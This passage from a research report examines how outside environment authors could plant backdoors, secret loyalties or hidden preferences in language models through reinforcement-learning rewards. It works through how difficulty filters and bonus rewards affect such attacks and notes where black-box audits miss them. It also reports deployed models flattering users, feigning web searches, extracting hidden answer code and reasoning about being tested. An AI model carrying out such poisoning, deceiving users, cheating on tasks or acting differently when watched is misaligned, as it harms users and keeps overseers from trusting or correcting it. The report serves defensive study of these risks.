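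After training, the protection disappears and the agent's action is actually carried out. In a test, the trigger made a small wheeled robot accelerate into an intersection and collide with another robot. Rathbun and colleagues describe this as the first reinforcement learning backdoor to carry over from a simulator to real robot hardware. They also report that in simulated robotics and video games, Daze works at least as well as earlier attacks, although those attacks could change rewards.

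For continuous controls, such as steering, an agent will almost never hit one exact value by chance, so the simulator accepts any action close enough to the target. This makes the behavior easier to find, as a lenient grader does for a language model.

### What carries over to language models

An environment can reward a behavior through its consequences, even if the grader measures only ordinary success. An environment author who controls tool replies and files can influence whether a model succeeds at its task. Suppose that a coding environment's tools worked reliably only after the model had imported a certain library. Rollouts that imported the library would earn more reward, and a developer who checked only the grader's code could miss this. None of these studies tested such an attack on a language model, but the training update works the same way whatever causes the difference in reward.

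The guarantees for SleeperNets and Daze carry over less easily to language models. The proofs describe the best policy and assume that training finds it. This is reasonable for an agent that tries all its actions many times, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step, and a useful behavior can take hundreds of steps. As with the drift penalty in the theory section, an author can know the best policy without knowing how long training will take to reach it.

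A language model also starts with strong habits, which can help or hinder an attacker. It can write an insecure program on its first attempt, whereas an agent that chose tokens at random would almost never write one. But safety training can make a particular answer much less likely than it would be if tokens were chosen at random. Attacks that depend on exploration therefore work differently on language models than on agents that start out acting randomly, so a 100 percent success rate in a video game is weak evidence about the chance of planting a rare behavior in a language model.

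### Loyalty as a disposition

Implanting a secret loyalty is more ambitious than implanting a triggered response. A model with a secret loyalty advances the interests of a particular person or organization, called the principal, while appearing to work normally. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, distinguish this from a standard backdoor, in which one fixed trigger produces one fixed response. A secret loyalty can activate under varied conditions and lead to actions the attacker did not specify in advance.

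It is therefore better understood as a disposition. The model has to recognize an opportunity, know what would help the principal and choose a suitable action. In the terms of the first section, this would be a new goal.

Lamerton and Roger used supervised fine-tuning to build what they describe as the first models with a narrow form of such a loyalty. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 60,000 artificial conversations. In some, a user held extreme views that would benefit a certain politician if the user acted on them, and the model encouraged the user to act. In others, the user held no such views or the politician was a different one, and the model refused.

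On new conversations of the same kind, the models showed the loyalty about 70 percent of the time when the conditions were right. They showed it in at most 2.5 percent of conversations without the extreme views and at most 1 percent of those about other politicians. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without the refusals encouraged users in 22 percent and 19 percent of these cases, respectively, so the refusals taught the model when not to act. Reward might teach this part easily, because an ordinary model already refuses such requests and a grader could reward it for doing so.

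The loyalty took far more data to train than a simple backdoor. With the same training method, 896 examples were enough for the 7-billion-parameter model to answer one fixed sentence with another in every test. The loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 examples to reach 70 percent. Lamerton and Roger attribute the difference to the complexity of the behavior. Part of the difference may come from safety training, which works against encouraging violence but not against repeating a harmless sentence.

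Even this much training probably did not produce a goal. Lamerton and Roger had an automated auditor, which was given the politician and the conditions, talk to the models. The three trained models showed the loyalty in 40 to 50 percent of audits, but the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave answers that looked loyal in 70 percent. When they mixed the harmful conversations with much larger amounts of ordinary data, the loyalty appeared in only three of 300 audits, even though the models still showed it in 55 to 65 percent of conversations like those used in training. They conclude that supervised training had produced an especially narrow behavior.

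The loyalty was nevertheless hard to detect by testing the model. Five kinds of simple tests never exposed it when the auditor did not know who the politician was, and exposed it in at most 17 percent of attempts when the auditor did. Reading the training data worked better. When a language model rated random samples for how concerning they were, one of the three highest-rated samples came from the harmful set, even when only about 3 percent of the data was harmful. A developer who trains with reward has no such demonstrations to read and would have to look for signs of loyalty in the rollouts, the tasks and the grader.

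### Could reward alone plant a loyalty?

No published experiment appears to have planted a secret loyalty through reward alone. The main obstacle is that the model must show the loyal behavior at least once before it can be rewarded. An ordinary model is unlikely to consider a hidden principal's interests while repairing a program, so a grader would rarely find such behavior to reward. Supervised training avoids this obstacle because an attacker can write out both the loyal action and the reasoning behind it.

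However, some parts of a loyalty may not be rare. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about prominent companies and governments, including what would benefit them, and on many texts by people who favor a side without admitting it. A model probably recommends a well-known vendor's products fairly often without being prompted to, and reward could strengthen that preference directly. If the model recommends them in 5 percent of its answers, a group of eight answers contains at least one such recommendation about a third of the time. Deliberately finding fault with a competitor's code and hiding the reason would be much rarer.

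An author could therefore reward several small preferences in different tasks. The model might learn a separate habit for each one, or a general preference for the vendor. Only a general preference would lead to loyal actions in situations that no task covered, and no experiment has shown that rewarding small preferences produces one.

Earlier training could also introduce a behavior that the model would not find through exploration. In *Shallow Beliefs*, reward on cheating made a model reason more about consequences only after training documents had linked cheating to those consequences. Similarly, a model that had acquired a weak loyalty in earlier training might act on it often enough for reward to strengthen it.

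### Broad traits from narrow reward

Rewarding a narrow behavior might also get around the exploration limit by producing a broader trait that no grader rewarded. The model trained by Huang and colleagues gave advice on breaking out of a software container, a subject they did not find in the training data. Its reasoning before the answer also changed from refusal to compliance, although the grader had seen only final answers. This was a single example, but Guo and colleagues measured a similar spread to harmful tool use and harmful code, and Jose and Stastny found broader misalignment after rewarding cheating on programming tasks. In all three cases, shared weights carried the effect to behavior that the model never had to discover during training. But the trait that spread was general, either compliance with harmful requests or misalignment, and the reward did not specify its details. An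 author who wanted loyalty to one vendor would need the narrow reward to produce that exact trait, and these results provide no evidence that an author could choose which trait spreads.

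## Evidence from production training

In most of the poisoning studies, researchers chose the training tasks themselves. Companies that train models for public use buy many of their tasks from outside suppliers, filter tasks by difficulty and combine several rewards. Some of these companies have described behaviors that a reward accidentally strengthened. These cases are the closest evidence from deployed models of what a planted reward might do.

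### Filters on difficulty

Many developers remove tasks whose rollouts all get the same reward, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from them. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University, samples 16 rollouts per task and drops the task for that step if the answers are all correct or all wrong. It keeps drawing tasks until the batch is full. When the developers added this filter, the score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 2024 AIME rose from 42 to 50 percent.

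Other developers filter tasks before training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that many keep only tasks that the starting model solves 20 to 80 percent of the time. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes filtering tasks during training instead, based on the share of correct rollouts.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of models with public training data and code, describes filtering both before and during training. Before training the 7-billion-parameter model, the developers sampled eight rollouts per task and removed tasks with more than five successes. This filter kept tasks with no successes, though the developers separately removed some chat tasks that were too hard for another model. During training, the software dropped every group of rollouts with identical rewards.

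The table shows the chance that each filter keeps a task that rewards only a hidden behavior, assuming eight rollouts for the 20-to-80-percent filter.

| Filter | Starting probability 3.5% | 0.5% | One in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO*, each time the task comes up | 43% | 7.7% | 0.0016% |
| 20 to 80 percent, once before training | 3.0% | 0.07% | practically 0 |
| *Olmo 3*, once before training | practically 100% | practically 100% | practically 100% |

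Filtering during training hinders the environment author little, because the model would have learned nothing from a group without a success, and the task can come up again. A lower limit on the success rate before training is more damaging because it removes the task for good, even if training on other tasks would later have made the behavior common enough to reward.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) argues that filters like *DAPO*'s mostly teach the model to avoid wrong answers on hard tasks, and do little to strengthen rare correct ones. With groups of 16 and a success rate of 0.5 percent, the average penalty per wrong answer becomes about 14 times as large, while the average advantage of a correct answer hardly changes. But the average penalty grows because the filter removes wrong answers that had an advantage of zero. Within a group that passes the filter, a lone success gets the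 same advantage as before.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) instead gives hard tasks more rollouts, which would also make a rare hidden behavior more likely to appear. *DAPO* and *Olmo 3* both leave out the drift penalty, so that penalty would not limit such a behavior once it appeared in training.

### A bonus on top of ordinary success

Difficulty filters do not exclude a task that rewards ordinary success and adds a bonus for a hidden behavior. Suppose a model solves a programming task half the time, and a correct program earns 1, or 1.2 if it also imports a certain library. The filter keeps this task because its difficulty is medium.

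If four of eight programs are correct and one of those four imports the library, GRPO gives that program an advantage of +1.28, the other three correct programs +0.90, and the four incorrect programs −0.99. The update therefore pushes the model toward correct programs in general, and about 42 percent harder toward the one that imports the library.

The bonus has a stronger effect when all eight programs are correct. The program that uses the library then gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, the same as if the others had failed. *DAPO* would drop this group because it checks whether the answers are correct. *Olmo 3* would keep it because the rewards differ, but it does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantage would be only +0.175. A developer who gets only a single number from an outside author's grader may not be able to separate correctness from the bonus.

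The exploration limit still applies. If the model imports the library once in a million attempts, the task passes the filter, but the model almost never receives the bonus.

### Who writes environments

In a 2026 article for the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain report on interviews and written answers from 18 people at environment startups and AI developers. Specialized startups, data suppliers such as Mercor and Surge, and the developers' own teams all write many environments. Barber and Denain think it likely that companies that partner with AI developers often help build environments around their own products. Such a company knows its software best, but it also has a commercial interest in how a model treats it.

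A task typically costs $200 to $2,000. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much, so suppliers also sell the same environment to several developers. One author's work could therefore be used to train several companies' models. Suppliers don't always know whether a customer will use an environment for reinforcement learning or to produce examples for supervised fine-tuning.

Several interviewees wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2 to 3 percent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. This is much more lenient than a 20 percent minimum. If a task rewards only a behavior that the model initially shows with a probability of 0.5 percent per rollout, the chance of at least one success in 128 rollouts is 47 percent. One interviewee suggested including some tasks that the model never solves at first, because they may become learnable later.

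The interviewees' main concern about quality was reward hacking. One said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved". A bonus given only for correct solutions would meet this standard. Interviewees also said that managing contractors and checking their work was harder than finding experts. An environment author could therefore be a contractor whom the developer never deals with directly.

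Some developers automate much of this work. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a language-model agent that created 1,827 environments. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the developers built coding environments from popular public code repositories and from sessions by employees and outside partners. One agent wrote the checks for the repository tasks, and another adjusted checks that were too easy or too hard.

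In that arrangement, someone who contributes to a public repository can influence the files the model reads, but not the grader. They could leave a hint in the files, but reward would reliably reinforce the hinted behavior only if it helped the model pass the developer's own checks.

### Behaviors that rewards strengthened by accident

Accounts of deployed models describe several unwanted behaviors that appeared or increased during training. Most of these accounts don't report how often the model showed the behavior beforehand, so readers can't tell whether reward created it or amplified it.

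**Flattery in GPT-4o.** In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

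OpenAI does not report how often GPT-4o was sycophantic before the training. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in the model for some time, so the training probably amplified an existing behavior, though some of the behavior may have been new. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests before the launch, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off.

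A bug in GPT-5.1's training rewarded superficial use of the web tool, according to an OpenAI text quoted by the forum user Jayjader. The model learned to do calculations in the browser while acting as if it had searched the web. This made up most of the model's deceptive behavior at deployment. The quoted text describes the behavior as novel but doesn't include how often it occurred before training, so the model may already have done it occasionally.

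**Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol.** METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated that the model could complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 11.3 hours. The estimated task length exceeded 270 hours when METR counted cheating as success.

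METR gives no cheating rate from before training and does not trace the cheating to a reward. It also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat. The case therefore shows that a deployed model cheats, but it is not evidence that reward created or even strengthened the behavior.

**Goblins.** OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "goblin" to a specific reward. Use of the word rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. Later analysis found that a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

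OpenAI then compared rollouts that contained the words "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts on the same task that did not. The reward, which was meant only to encourage the Nerdy personality, tended to favor the rollouts with these words in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

The developers applied that reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. This is close to a test that the research on hints lacks, in which only hinted tasks earn the reward. It suggests that, because the weights are shared, rewarding a behavior under one prompt can increase it by nearly the same proportion under ordinary prompts.

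The result is consistent with the studies of inoculation prompting, which found that requesting a behavior in the prompt weakens its spread, because the published parts of the Nerdy prompt ask for playful language but don't mention creatures. OpenAI also found many creature words in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, so imitation probably helped the habit spread from one model to the next.

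OpenAI reports only relative increases. A 175 percent increase requires a starting rate above zero, so the model already used the word before the increase. But without that starting rate, the case does not show how rare a behavior can be and still spread this way.

**Reasoning about being tested.** In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) studied part of the reinforcement learning for o3, a reasoning model, before any safety training. On tests of whether the model behaves as its developers intend, the share of attempts in which it wrote that it might be in such a test rose from a starting rate of 2 percent to 20.6 percent.

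The behavior was therefore already present at the start of the study period, although it may have been less common before any reinforcement learning. None of the training environments were tests of this kind, and on ability tests the model never wrote that it was undergoing such a test. The increase must have carried over from other behavior.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that a broader habit of reasoning about graders and oversight became more common on both kinds of test. They think this habit helps models earn reward in many environments, but they do not trace it to a particular reward.

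The change was also hard to see in the model's written reasoning. The researchers needed extensive manual reading to notice that words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly referred to oversight outside the task. By release, such reasoning had fallen from 54.9 to 2.7 percent on one test. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning this way or had only stopped writing it down.

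### The trade-off between reach and concealment

These cases and the earlier experiments suggest that the methods for teaching rarer behavior also leave more evidence for a developer to find. This is an inference from separate studies, none of which tested it directly.

| Method | How it extends what reward can teach | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | makes the model more likely to try the behavior | text in the prompt or files |
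| Demonstration | shows the model how to perform the behavior | an example in the prompt or files |
| Dense reward | gives credit for coming closer to the behavior | code that describes the steps or the target |
| Adaptive stages | make each new step easier to discover | code that tracks the model's progress |
| Reward for a common behavior | does not extend it | a difference in scores between otherwise similar rollouts |

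Anyone who read Guo and colleagues' poisoned tasks or Clay and colleagues' dense-reward graders could see what they rewarded. By contrast, OpenAI did not clearly notice its model's references to goblins until November 2025 and did not retire the Nerdy personality until March 2026, even though it had written the reward and the odd words were visible in the model's outputs.

However, a behavior that shows in ordinary use is not hidden, even if its reward is hard to find. To hide a preference for one vendor's library, the author would have to make it depend on a trigger that appears in some of the tasks. An ordinary-looking feature of the tasks might be harder to spot than the long instructions in Guo and colleagues' experiments, but no study in this report has tested such a trigger with reward alone.

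Evidence in a file also protects the developer only if someone looks at it. Reading every task is feasible for a few hundred environments but difficult for tens of thousands, and a run can produce millions of rollouts. OpenAI's comparison of rollouts on the same task works at that scale and can expose a small bonus, but the investigators already knew which words to look for. A developer who didn't know what to look for would have to compare many features of the rollouts, and some would correlate with reward by chance or because they help with the task.

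### No known case of a planted behavior

A web search on December 4, 2026, found no public case of an environment vendor planting a behavior in a customer's model, only experimental attacks, such as those in *Malice in Agentland* (2026), which includes poisoned environments among its threats. The search did not cover news archives, so it could have missed a reported case.

Even a thorough search would reveal little about how often vendors try to plant behaviors. Barber and Denain describe a market that operates largely in private, and a developer that found a planted behavior might not publish it. A successful attempt could also look like an accident. If an outside supplier had written the Nerdy reward, the evidence in OpenAI's account would not show whether the supplier had favored goblins on purpose.
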